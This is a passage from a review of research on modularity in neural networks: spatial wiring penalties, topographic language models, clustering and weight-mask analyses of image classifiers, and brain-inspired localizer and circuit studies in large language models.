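Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks (seRNNs), which also appeared in 2023, support the same conclusion. They learned under both spatial and communication constraints and developed modular "small-world" wiring, in which most connections are local but signals still need few steps to cross the network. Units with similar functions ended up near each other, but the networks still used a mixed-selective code, in which single units respond to combinations of task variables, so spatial order didn't give each unit its own meaning.

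Other researchers use such networks to study the brain itself. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that only spatially embedded networks predicted human fMRI activity, and that the prediction depended on the true arrangement of brain regions. The networks took on the spatial structure early in training, then lost part of it as they learned the task. These results support the idea that geometry shapes brains, but they provide little evidence about language models, whose units have no such geometry.

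### Separate wiring without separate jobs

All of these designs let the wiring develop. Béna and Goodman fixed it by hand to test whether separate wiring is enough to make parts of a network specialize. In their first experiment, two halves of a network specialized in their own digits only when almost no connections ran between them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the test with halves of 25 units and found the same pattern. Specialization was still weak at a structural modularity Q above 0.4, which researchers usually consider very modular. At Q = 0.4, about 70 of the 625 possible connections between the halves remain in each direction.

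They then varied other conditions to find out what does produce specialization:

- Inputs: when the two digits were often the same, the halves specialized less, because recognizing one digit already gave information about the other.
- Resources: fewer units and fewer connections between the halves both led to more specialization. If both halves received both digits, they began to specialize only when they were too small to recognize two digits each.
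- Outputs: when the halves competed to give the answer, one of them often made all the decisions and therefore had to know both digits. The other supplied context. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a division of labour too, though their measures don't register it.

Specialization also changed within a single run of the network. It dropped as soon as the halves exchanged signals over many connections, and with noisy images it kept falling as they continued to communicate. While only one digit was visible, both halves specialized in that digit. An ablation at one time step could therefore show a clear division of labour that disappears by the next step.

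Béna and Goodman suggest that specialization may have required such extreme separation because the halves only needed to exchange one bit. In a task that needs more communication, specialization might rise at a lower Q. Still, separate inputs, separate subtasks and largely separate wiring were not enough to make the halves specialize.

### Topographic language models

A topographic model assigns its units to positions on a sheet and encourages them to form an orderly map, as in the cortex. Several recent ones are language models. Most of them don't measure wiring, although researchers often describe them as applying the brain's wiring economy.

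Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a transformer about the size of the small version of GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens. They arranged the 784 outputs of every attention and MLP layer on a 28 by 28 grid and added this term to the loss for each layer:

S = ½ · (1 − corr(r, 1/distance))

Here r is the correlation between the activations of two units, and the outer correlation runs over pairs of units in small neighbourhoods. S is 0 when similarity follows closeness perfectly and ½ when the two are unrelated. The formula contains no weights, so two neighbouring units can lower S by rising and falling together, even if they have no connection and get their inputs from opposite ends of the previous layer. A strong negative connection between neighbours in a recurrent network would be a short wire, but it can make their activations move in opposite directions and so raise S. Rathi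 and colleagues call the property that S measures spatial smoothness, and treat it as a stand-in for wiring length that is easy to compute.

When every layer used the same assignment of units to positions, the model learned to satisfy the spatial term by carrying one pattern through the whole network. Rathi and colleagues prevented this shortcut by giving each layer its own random assignment.

The finished model had patches of units that preferred verbs and others that preferred nouns. The researchers measured this clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random map and near 1 when neighbours are alike. The score was 0.48 in the topographic model, 0.11 in a control without the spatial term and 0.96 in human fMRI data. The spatial term rewards any smooth map and contains no information about nouns or verbs, so the patches' preferences for them came from learning to predict text. The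 model's clustering was strong for concrete words (0.80) and weak for abstract ones (0.23), as in one human study.

Brain scans average over many neighbouring neurons, so comparisons with them need care. Rathi and colleagues imitated this averaging by blurring the activations across the grid. Clustering rose to 0.81 in the topographic model, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.60 in the control, so blurring can produce much of the apparent order in a blurred map.

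Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024), in *Topoformer*, restricted the connections instead of adding a spatial term. They list Jacobs and Jordan's work among the classic approaches behind such models. An attention head normally compares one token's list of numbers, the query, with another token's list, the key, entry by entry. In Topoformer, each key entry is compared with the sum of a pool of neighbouring query entries, and each output unit receives signals only from nearby units. To get clear maps, the researchers also had to start those output connections with large positive weights.

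Topoformer's maps were smooth but didn't always contain specialized patches. When Rathi and colleagues tested a version of it on nouns and verbs, Moran's I, a measure of smoothness, was 0.66, higher than in their own model before blurring. But only about 11% of the units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs, and they found no clusters selective for either.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) used a spatial smoothness term like TopoLM's on a larger scale. They took a trained model with about 3 billion parameters that handles images, sound and text, placed units from all its layers on one sheet, and fine-tuned it with this term. They then looked for counterparts of human brain networks using contrasts from neuroscience, such as sentences versus lists of made-up words. They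 report the strength of each preference as d′, which is usually the difference between two average responses divided by the typical spread of the responses.

| Network | Contrast | d′ | How often the preferred condition gives the larger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences against lists of made-up words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand, active in many difficult tasks | Arithmetic against questions about stories | 0.54 | 65% |
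| Theory of mind, reasoning about other people's beliefs | False beliefs against outdated photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped responses with equal spread, and 50% would mean no preference. The theory-of-mind result has a p-value below 0.001, but even a slight preference can be highly significant in a test over 598 units. The effect is weak, so calling these units a theory-of-mind network overstates it.

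For faces, d′ was 0.36. When the researchers suppressed the 10% of vision units most selective for faces, face identification fell almost to zero, but performance on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected. Suppressing units selective for those other categories left face identification almost intact. This is good evidence that the face-selective units contribute specifically to face identification in the fine-tuned model.

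A control model fine-tuned without the spatial term matched human response profiles in the visual areas about as well as the model trained with it, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar ablations are possible in models without a map. The effect of ablating a patch therefore isn't evidence that the spatial term created the patch's function. The spatial term does add compact patches, which researchers can stimulate or suppress much as they would a patch of cortex.

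### Readability, performance and scale

These experiments give fairly strong evidence that spatial pressure can produce anatomical modules in artificial networks. The comparison with shuffled positions in *Growing Brains* is especially clear, because the networks trained without a distance penalty failed the same test. But spatial pressure often includes more than a penalty on length. BIMT also swaps neurons, and Béna and Goodman observe that in two earlier studies, spatially embedded networks developed modular features only with some extra regularization or optimization technique.

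Networks can form functional modules without a cost on distance. Kashtan and Alon's networks became modular because their goals changed, and recurrent networks in which no distances were defined also formed functional groups. Finding a functional module in an ordinary language model therefore doesn't show that a hidden pressure to save wiring produced it.

Spatial pressure usually lowers performance a little, but not in every test:

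| Work and test | Without spatial pressure | With spatial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Binhuraib and colleagues, film reviews, one-layer model | 83% | 81% with pooled queries; 75% with local outputs as well |
| Binhuraib and colleagues, GLUE (language tasks), 16-layer model | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Rathi and colleagues, BLiMP (grammar) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
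| Rathi and colleagues, GLUE | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, OmniBench (images, sound and text) | 43.7% | 43.8% |

The 16-layer Topoformer also had to use a single attention head per layer. An ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1 on GLUE, so the design as a whole lowered the score by nearly 3 points. TopoLM predicted text slightly worse than its control, with a validation loss of 3.075 against 2.966, so the probability it gave the correct next token was about 10% lower on average (geometric mean).

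The multimodal model's unchanged score is encouraging, but the fine-tuning protected that score by using only about 4,500 videos and rewarding the model for reproducing its original outputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues say it is still unknown what effect the spatial term would have with much more data or in training from scratch.

The gain in readability is clearest in the smallest networks. A drawing with a few dozen lines can show that a formula splits into independent parts, but nobody can read a drawing of 3 billion weights. Larger models yield a map with visible patches, and researchers still have to test a patch like any other set of units before they can say what it does. Liu and colleagues describe their tasks as toy problems and leave open whether BIMT works at larger scales. They suggest fine-tuning large language models with it to make them easier to interpret. Fine-tuning would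 change the model, so researchers would have to check that what they find in it also holds for the original.

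## Measuring modules in networks trained without such a cost

Most networks are trained without a penalty for long connections, so any modules in them must come from the task, the design or the training procedure. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups looked for modules in small networks and image classifiers trained this way. Their results differ, largely because they defined modules differently and used different baselines for what would occur by chance.

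### Scoring a division

To measure structural modularity, researchers treat the network as a graph in which each unit is a point and each connection is an edge. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the connection's weight. An algorithm called spectral clustering then searches for a way to divide the points into a chosen number of groups with little weight between the groups.

The normalized cut, or n-cut, scores the result. A unit's degree is the total strength of its edges. For each group, the n-cut takes the weight of the edges that leave the group and divides it by the total degree of the group's units. It then adds up these fractions:

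n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group) / (total degree of the group)

Suppose four units, A, B, C and D, are connected by edges A–B and C–D, each with strength 3, and B–C, with strength 1. Their degrees are 3, 4, 4 and 3.

- The division AB/CD cuts only B–C. Each group has a total degree of 7, so the score is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29.
- The division AC/BD cuts all three edges, with a total strength of 7. The score is 7/7 + 7/7 = 2, the worst possible for two groups.

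Cutting off A alone scores 3/3 + 3/11, or about 1.27, because all of A's weight leaves its group. Dividing by the degree thus makes the algorithm less likely to split off single units.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's edge weight that goes to other groups. This share is 1/7 for AB/CD and 1 for AC/BD.

### Comparing networks with their own shuffled weights

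Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, applied this score to networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They then pruned the networks, removing 90% of the weights during further training. Although the experiment did not penalize distance, it did borrow a pressure from biology, because they chose pruning on the grounds that pressure to minimize connections plausibly causes modularity in biological systems.

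A few large weights among many small ones can make some division of a network look good. Filan and colleagues therefore used a null model. They randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, then clustered the shuffled network and calculated its n-cut. They did this 320 times for each trained network.

All ten Fashion-MNIST networks were more modular (had a lower n-cut) than all 320 of their shuffles. So were seven of the ten MNIST networks (reported as two-thirds in the paper's text) and one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Five CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than every one of their shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks had learned their task poorly, with a test accuracy of about 42%.

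These differences were consistent but small. With four groups, the average n-cut was 2.00 for MNIST and 1.88 for Fashion-MNIST, so on average about 50% and 47% of a group's edge weight connected it to other groups. The shares were 51% and 50% in the shuffled networks, and 58% to 61% in networks with untrained random weights. The paper therefore calls the trained networks "rather monolithic" in an absolute sense, although many were more modular than chance.

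The paper's appendix shows how much the results depend on the analysis. Each number below is the count of networks, out of ten, that beat all of their shuffles:

| Version of the test | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups, after pruning | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Four groups, before pruning | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Four groups, after pruning, shuffling only the non-zero weights | 7 | 0 | 0 |
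| Two groups, after pruning | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Four groups, after pruning, trained with dropout | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Before pruning, when the networks were most like ordinary ones, only those trained on Fashion-MNIST were consistently modular. At that stage, all ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less modular than every one of their shuffled versions.

Shuffling only the non-zero weights is a stricter comparison, because it preserves the pattern of connections that pruning left behind. No Fashion-MNIST network beat all of these shuffles, though each beat at least about three quarters of them. The pattern of surviving connections may therefore account for part of the original result.

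With two groups, the results reversed, and the only networks that passed were nine CIFAR-10 networks. Results for seven and ten groups resembled those for four, so Filan, Hod and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold unless the number of groups is very small.

They also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. When the networks couldn't learn the labels, they were no more modular after pruning than their shuffles. With a smaller set of 3,000 images, the networks memorized the labels, and all ten were more modular than every one of their shuffles. The ten networks' average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Modular weights therefore seem to accompany learning, even when the labels are arbitrary. Because such a task has no meaningful parts to divide among modules, modular wiring is weak evidence that a network has broken a problem into parts a person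 would recognize.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to larger image classifiers, with mixed results. Six published models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were more modular than 99 of their 100 shuffles. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually weren't more modular than their shuffles unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning. One of the ImageNet models, Inception-V3, also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, which Filan and colleagues attribute to the modular structure its designers gave it.

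### Testing whether the groups have functions

Groups found in the weights may have no distinct function. In their 2020 paper, Filan and colleagues tested this in one Fashion-MNIST network, trained with dropout and divided into ten groups. They ablated the part of each group that lay in a single layer, because different layers tend to do different work.

Nine of the 24 parts counted as important, meaning that ablating the part lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than ablating any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. The most important part contained about a quarter of the first layer's units. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for the random sets. These results show that some groups of units mattered in one network, but they don't show what those groups did.

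Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated such tests on several kinds of image classifier. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and asked two questions:

- Importance: how much does accuracy fall when the group is ablated?
- Coherence: do the group's units respond to the same thing? One test synthesized an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. Another checked whether ablation hurt some image classes much more than others.

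Every kind of classifier tested had more highly important groups than chance would predict, but the typical group was not always important. In VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, ablating a typical group found from the weights did about 1.5 times as much damage as ablating a random one. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, it did only about half as much damage, even though a few groups were highly important. Reporting only the average would have hidden those few groups, and reporting only the best groups would have exaggerated the network's modularity.

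A single synthesized image usually activated a group more strongly than a random set of units, so the units in a group detected fairly similar features. But the groups didn't correspond to classes. In every kind of network tested this way, ablating a group spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than ablating a random set. A group might, for example, respond to a texture that helps to recognize many kinds of object. The method cannot identify what a group does, so Hod and colleagues recommend it for finding groups worth closer study.

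### Finding the weights that a function needs

Another approach starts with a function and searches for the weights it needs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that clustering units can miss functional modules, because two functions may use the same units but different weights. They treat a module as the set of weights required for a chosen function, and find it by training a weight mask:

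1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch that is either on or off, with a 90% chance of being on at the start.
3. Train only these chances, using examples of one subtask and a penalty that favours switching weights off.
4. Keep the weights whose chance of being on ends above one half.

Each switch is either on or off, because a mask that could rescale weights might change the function the network computes. A further test is to invert the mask, which removes the weights found for one subtask. This should impair performance on that subtask but not on any other that has its own weights.

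Researchers can use weight masks to test separately whether different functions have their own weights and whether a network reuses the same weights when a task requires the same function twice. An engineer would want both properties in a modular system.

To test whether networks use separate weights for different operations, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, which suggests some specialization in the hidden layers.

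To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The two sums require exactly the same calculation. If the network reused its weights, removing those needed for the first sum would also ruin the second. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary feedforward network and of a recurrent one, an LSTM:

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
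|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those found for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those found for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice. This contradicts the prediction, based on interference between tasks, that tasks will share weights for a common step. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is difficult because the same weights must both carry information to the right place and transform it. It may be easier for a network to learn the calculation again than to bring both pairs of numbers to one shared set of weights.

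A researcher who expects one location for each function could find the weights for a + b and call them the network's addition module. Ablating those weights would support this claim if the researcher tested only a + b.

Weight masks also have a weakness, because training a mask might create a subnetwork that the original network never used. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had shown that even networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well. Inverting the masks partly addresses this objection. Removing the weights found for a + b greatly reduced accuracy on that sum, so the intact network must have depended on at least some of them.

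In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues also found weights that mattered mainly for one class. They trained a mask on all of CIFAR-10 except one class, so that the mask removed the weights only that class needed. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

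This result is compatible with Hod and colleagues' finding that groups of strongly connected units don't correspond to classes, because a network can contain weights that a class needs without having a separate group of units for each class. Hod and colleagues started with the groups and checked whether they served particular classes, while Csordás and colleagues searched directly for the weights that a class needed, wherever they were in the network.

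### Grouping units by their inputs or outputs

Functional modules can also depend on whether researchers group units by their inputs or their outputs. In the four-unit network that computes a sum and a difference, units 1 and 2 become more active when x grows, and units 3 and 4 become more active when y grows. Grouping by inputs would therefore pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while grouping by outputs would pair 1 with 3, which both feed the sum, and 2 with 4, which both feed the difference.

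Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found the same kind of disagreement in trained networks. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, discarded 21 with less than 80% accuracy, and grouped the units in each hidden layer by eight measures of similarity. Four measures compared how units respond to inputs, and the other four compared how changes in the units affect the output or the loss. Measures of the same kind largely agreed on which units belonged together, but the two kinds agreed little with each other.

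Training made the groupings by input more consistent with one another, but much of the agreement among groupings by output was already present in untrained networks. If several output-based measures agree, a researcher therefore needs to check whether they also agree before training.

Lange and colleagues expected dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many units. Instead it raised their modularity score more than any other training method they tried, while the number of groups hardly changed. They concluded that dropout makes units within a group behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. The high score came from this redundancy, which has little to do with dividing a problem into parts. It may also explain why dropout produced so many modular networks in the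 2020 study.

Lange and colleagues measure modularity with a score called Q, which they calculate from the similarity between units instead of the connections between them. They point out that Q's baseline for chance was designed for graphs of connections and may not be right for similarities.

### How the tasks affect the result

Some tasks are better suited to a modular network. Filan and colleagues placed two small images side by side and trained networks on two versions of a task. In the first, both images belonged to the same class and the network had to name it. In the second, the classes were independent and the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum, so it could process the images separately before combining the results. Networks trained on the second version were more modular relative to their shuffles, but not in absolute terms, since their n-cuts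 were no lower.

Larger sets of tasks have produced clearer functional groups. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 256 units on the 20 tasks that *Growing Brains* later used, and sorted its units into functional groups in the same way. Ablating a group mainly impaired performance on the tasks in which its units were active.

The tasks alone did not determine these groups. Networks whose units could give negative outputs formed far fewer of them, which fits the energy argument that non-negative activity can favour separate units. When the network learned the tasks one after another with a method that limits forgetting, its units contributed to more varied mixtures of tasks. Yang and colleagues found these mixtures similar to those recorded in the prefrontal cortex.

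In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues tested whether an image network would come to separate face recognition from object recognition, as the human brain does. They trained one network to identify faces, another to classify objects and a third to do both. The networks trained on a single task did poorly on the other. The third learned both tasks well and largely separated them in its later layers, where ablating the filters most important for either task mainly damaged performance on that task.

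This is good evidence that a functional division like the brain's can arise without a penalty on distance or a built-in face module. But the researchers had trained the network to tell individual faces apart, which an ordinary object classifier doesn't have to do. Separation also occurred to varying degrees for other kinds of objects, so the result doesn't show that faces are unique.

### Module communities in language models

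Research since 2025 has moved to language models. The next section describes one such study, which used 46 tasks. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used a much coarser definition of a module. They counted each large weight matrix in a transformer, such as the one that produces an attention layer's queries, as one module.

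They studied three related models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Their method linked mental skills to matrices in three steps:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 chose which of 53 skills, such as working memory, planning or empathy, each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required.
2. For each dataset, Bhandari and colleagues pruned the model and recorded how much of each matrix survived.
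3. They combined the two sets of results to connect skills with matrices, then used an algorithm to find communities of related skills and of related matrices.

The communities of skills matched four categories from cognitive science (memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition) about as well as expected by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match, the scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08. But communities of matrices differed in their mixtures of skills, so the matrices were not interchangeable.

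Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the matrices in a community on datasets that matched its skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random selection of matrices, but didn't produce clearly better accuracy. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best.

They conclude that skills are less localized in these models than in the human brain. They compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, where they say specialized regions depend heavily on one another. In their discussion they once call the models' skills "more rigidly localized", but this contradicts their results.

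The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that these groupings of weight matrices don't match the chosen categories of human skills. The method could miss a function localized to a few hundred weights within one matrix. The skill labels are also doubtful, since they include echoic memory (the brief retention of sounds), although the models received only text. In the fine-tuning test, the random selections often used matrices of the same type, one or two layers away from the chosen ones. If neighbouring layers do similar work, this comparison would hide a real advantage of choosing the right region. The comparison with brains is indirect, because Bhandari and colleagues took their descriptions of animal brains from other research instead of applying the same measurements to brains and models.

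## Searching language models for the brain's functional networks

Bhandari and colleagues compared whole weight matrices with categories of human skills and found no match. Since 2025, five other studies have examined much smaller parts of language models, such as single units or the connections between components. All five base their hypotheses on known networks in the human brain and intervene on the model to test what its parts do. Their results conflict, partly because they select and ablate those parts in different ways.

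### The brain's networks and how a localizer finds them

In neuroscience, a functional network is a set of brain regions that respond to the same kinds of task, even if some of the regions are far apart. Four such networks matter here:

- The language network lies mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. It responds strongly to sentences, whether a person reads or hears them, and only weakly to lists of made-up words.
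- The multiple-demand network covers frontal and parietal regions on both sides. It responds more to the harder version of many kinds of task, including arithmetic and logic puzzles.
- The theory-of-mind network lies around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and along the brain's midline. It responds when people reason about what someone believes, wants or intends.
- The intuitive-physics network responds when people judge how objects will behave, for example whether they will fall.

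Some of the evidence that language is separate from other kinds of thinking comes from brain damage. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) cite studies of people with damage only in the language areas, who had severe trouble with language but could still largely do arithmetic, reason and work out what others believe. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that not all neuroscientists accept such a sharp division. Some critics object that the case for it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others question whether language and its uses can be separated at all.

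Neuroscientists find a network in a particular person by using a localizer, a pair of contrasting stimulus sets. For the language network, the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words in a scanner, and the researchers keep the regions that respond more to the sentences. Visual regions respond to both sets, so the comparison excludes them. The multiple-demand localizer contrasts hard sums with easy ones, and the theory-of-mind localizer contrasts stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Both stories involve wrong information, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to think about a mind.

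The same procedure works on a language model. Researchers run both stimulus sets through the model and calculate a t-value for each unit:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations on the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.8 on made-up words, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. With 240 stimuli in each set, t is about 4.4, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. With only 10 in each set, the same difference gives a t of about 0.9. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,500 would have a t-value above 2.5 by chance alone with sets that small, so the unit with a real preference would be hard to identify.

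A localizer only measures responses. A unit may respond very differently to two sets of stimuli without affecting the model's next word, so researchers also ablate the units they find.

### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localizer to 18 models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They recorded the output of every transformer block, which consists of an attention layer and the MLP after it. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 units in total. The units with the highest t-values formed the model's "language network".

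They then ablated these units in ten models by setting them to zero. Ablating 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with a large standardized effect of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. When they ablated 1% of the units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with little more than repetitions of "fool", whereas it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they ablated 1% at random.

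The selected units also resembled the human language network in their responses to new stimuli. They responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled words or sentences with made-up content words. They also responded more strongly to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, which is informative because neither was used to select the units. Small sets of these units predicted recordings from the human language network better than random sets of the same size.

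The random controls show that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but not that they matter only for language. Ablation hurt performance on grammar and sentiment judgments much more than on two tests of inference, which suggests some selectivity. But a model that keeps repeating "fool" would presumably fail most tasks that require a written answer.

Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation. Language models contain a few outlier units with activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for differences in activation could pick out these units because their values are large. Other researchers have found that storing the values of such units less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so setting them to zero could do great damage whether or not they are involved in language.

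This objection is weaker for selection than for ablation. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the standard deviations and the difference between the averages by 20, so t doesn't change. Large activations alone therefore cannot put a unit at the top of the ranking, although an outlier with a consistent preference for sentences could still get there. The objection still applies to ablation, because random sets of units would rarely contain many outliers. A fairer control would ablate units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

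### Units for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues obtained mixed results when they moved beyond language. Ablating the multiple-demand units damaged reasoning significantly more than ablating random units in only three of the ten models. The corresponding effect for theory of mind appeared in four.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested these two localizers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind localizer used 10 false-belief stories and 10 photograph stories. The multiple-demand localizer used 100 sums with numbers between 100 and 200 and 100 with numbers up to 20.

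Jamaa and colleagues set the 1% of units with the highest t-values to zero and compared the damage with two controls, zeroing a random 1% and zeroing the 1% with the lowest t-values. Three tests measured theory of mind and three measured mathematical or visual reasoning. Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, a collection of mathematical problems, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more harm than zeroing the top or random ones.

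The bottom units were a poor control, which makes the result for MATH less strange. The paper describes them as the least activated, but according to its appendix they are the units with the lowest t-values, which can be negative. A unit with a strongly negative t-value responds much more to easy sums than to hard ones, so it may well take part in arithmetic. This doesn't explain why disabling the top units did no more damage than disabling random ones.

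Jamaa and colleagues also ablated each localizer's units and measured accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests. On all three, ablating the arithmetic localizer's units lowered accuracy more than ablating the theory-of-mind localizer's units. Some drop from ablating the arithmetic units would fit the brain analogy, because the brain's multiple-demand network takes part in many difficult tasks. But if the analogy held, ablating the theory-of-mind units should have lowered accuracy the most.

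With so few stories, the theory-of-mind localizer may have selected units largely by chance. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimuli were too narrow. They add that the outputs of whole blocks may be too coarse and that researchers should also examine activations inside the blocks.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used far more material. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Human brain scans suggest some overlap between the two. The researchers first tested 48 models on both abilities, and models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68). A model's theory of mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did.

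For the localizers, GPT-5 wrote 1,400 new stimuli modelled on material from earlier brain-scanning experiments. Some pairs used the same story with different questions. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The question in the theory-of-mind version is what Ben believes about Nora's offer, and in the control it is how much money he will have. These versions are much more closely matched than a story about a person and a story about a photograph.

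They ablated up to 1% of the units in 20 models by setting them to zero. As controls, they ablated equally many units with t-values closest to zero, which avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' bottom units. Across all models and localizers, ablating the selected units harmed both theory of mind and pragmatics more than ablating the controls did. On the scale of their statistical model, the harm was 0.25 for theory of mind, only 0.06 more than the control, and 0.30 for pragmatics, only 0.07 more. Ablating units with no preference for theory-of-mind stimuli therefore caused roughly three quarters as much harm.

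One of the six predictions failed. Ablating the selected units did not reliably harm pragmatics more than general language, so it is unclear how specific those units are. Ablating units from two of the localizers also harmed entity tracking, which requires a model to remember where objects are. Many theory-of-mind questions are about who saw an object move, so these units might help the model keep track of a scene without representing beliefs. Ablating units from the localizer based on communicative intent, which seemed closest to pragmatics, did no more harm than its control.

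Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared units "suggestive", which seems right. They also caution that nobody has tested their new stimuli in human brain scans, so the results can't establish that the models are organized like human brains.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead of responsive units. They took their hypothesis from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), in which Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence covers the form of language, including grammar and word meanings, and depends on the language network in humans. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge. If models are organized like brains, circuits for formal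 tasks should overlap strongly with one another and only slightly with circuits for functional tasks.

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of a made-up word, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital and remembering which box contains an apple. Each example had an altered version with a different correct answer. For instance, "The keys on the cabinet" became "The key on the cabinet".

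They searched for circuits in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each connection between components affects the answer. They used a refinement of attribution patching that calculates the slope at several points between the original and altered inputs, so it copes better with curved responses.
2. Keep the connections with the largest estimated effects and give all the others the values they would have on the altered input.
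3. Add connections until the circuit recovers at least 85% of the model's performance.

They measure the recovered share, called faithfulness, as

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the full model's score, m₀ is its score on the altered input and m_C is the circuit's score. If the model scores 0.9 on the original input and −0.7 on the altered one, a circuit with a score of 0.66 has a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6, or 85%. The test shows that the circuit is sufficient for most of the performance, which ablating a few units cannot show.

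Overlap here means the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional one. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, so the measure could detect closely related tasks. But formal tasks overlapped little more with one another than with functional ones, and Hanna and colleagues found no single circuit for language.

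The more two circuits differ in size, the lower their maximum overlap on this measure. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for naming an object's colour contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, but removing the connections common to all the circuits reduced the median overlap across pairs of tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10.

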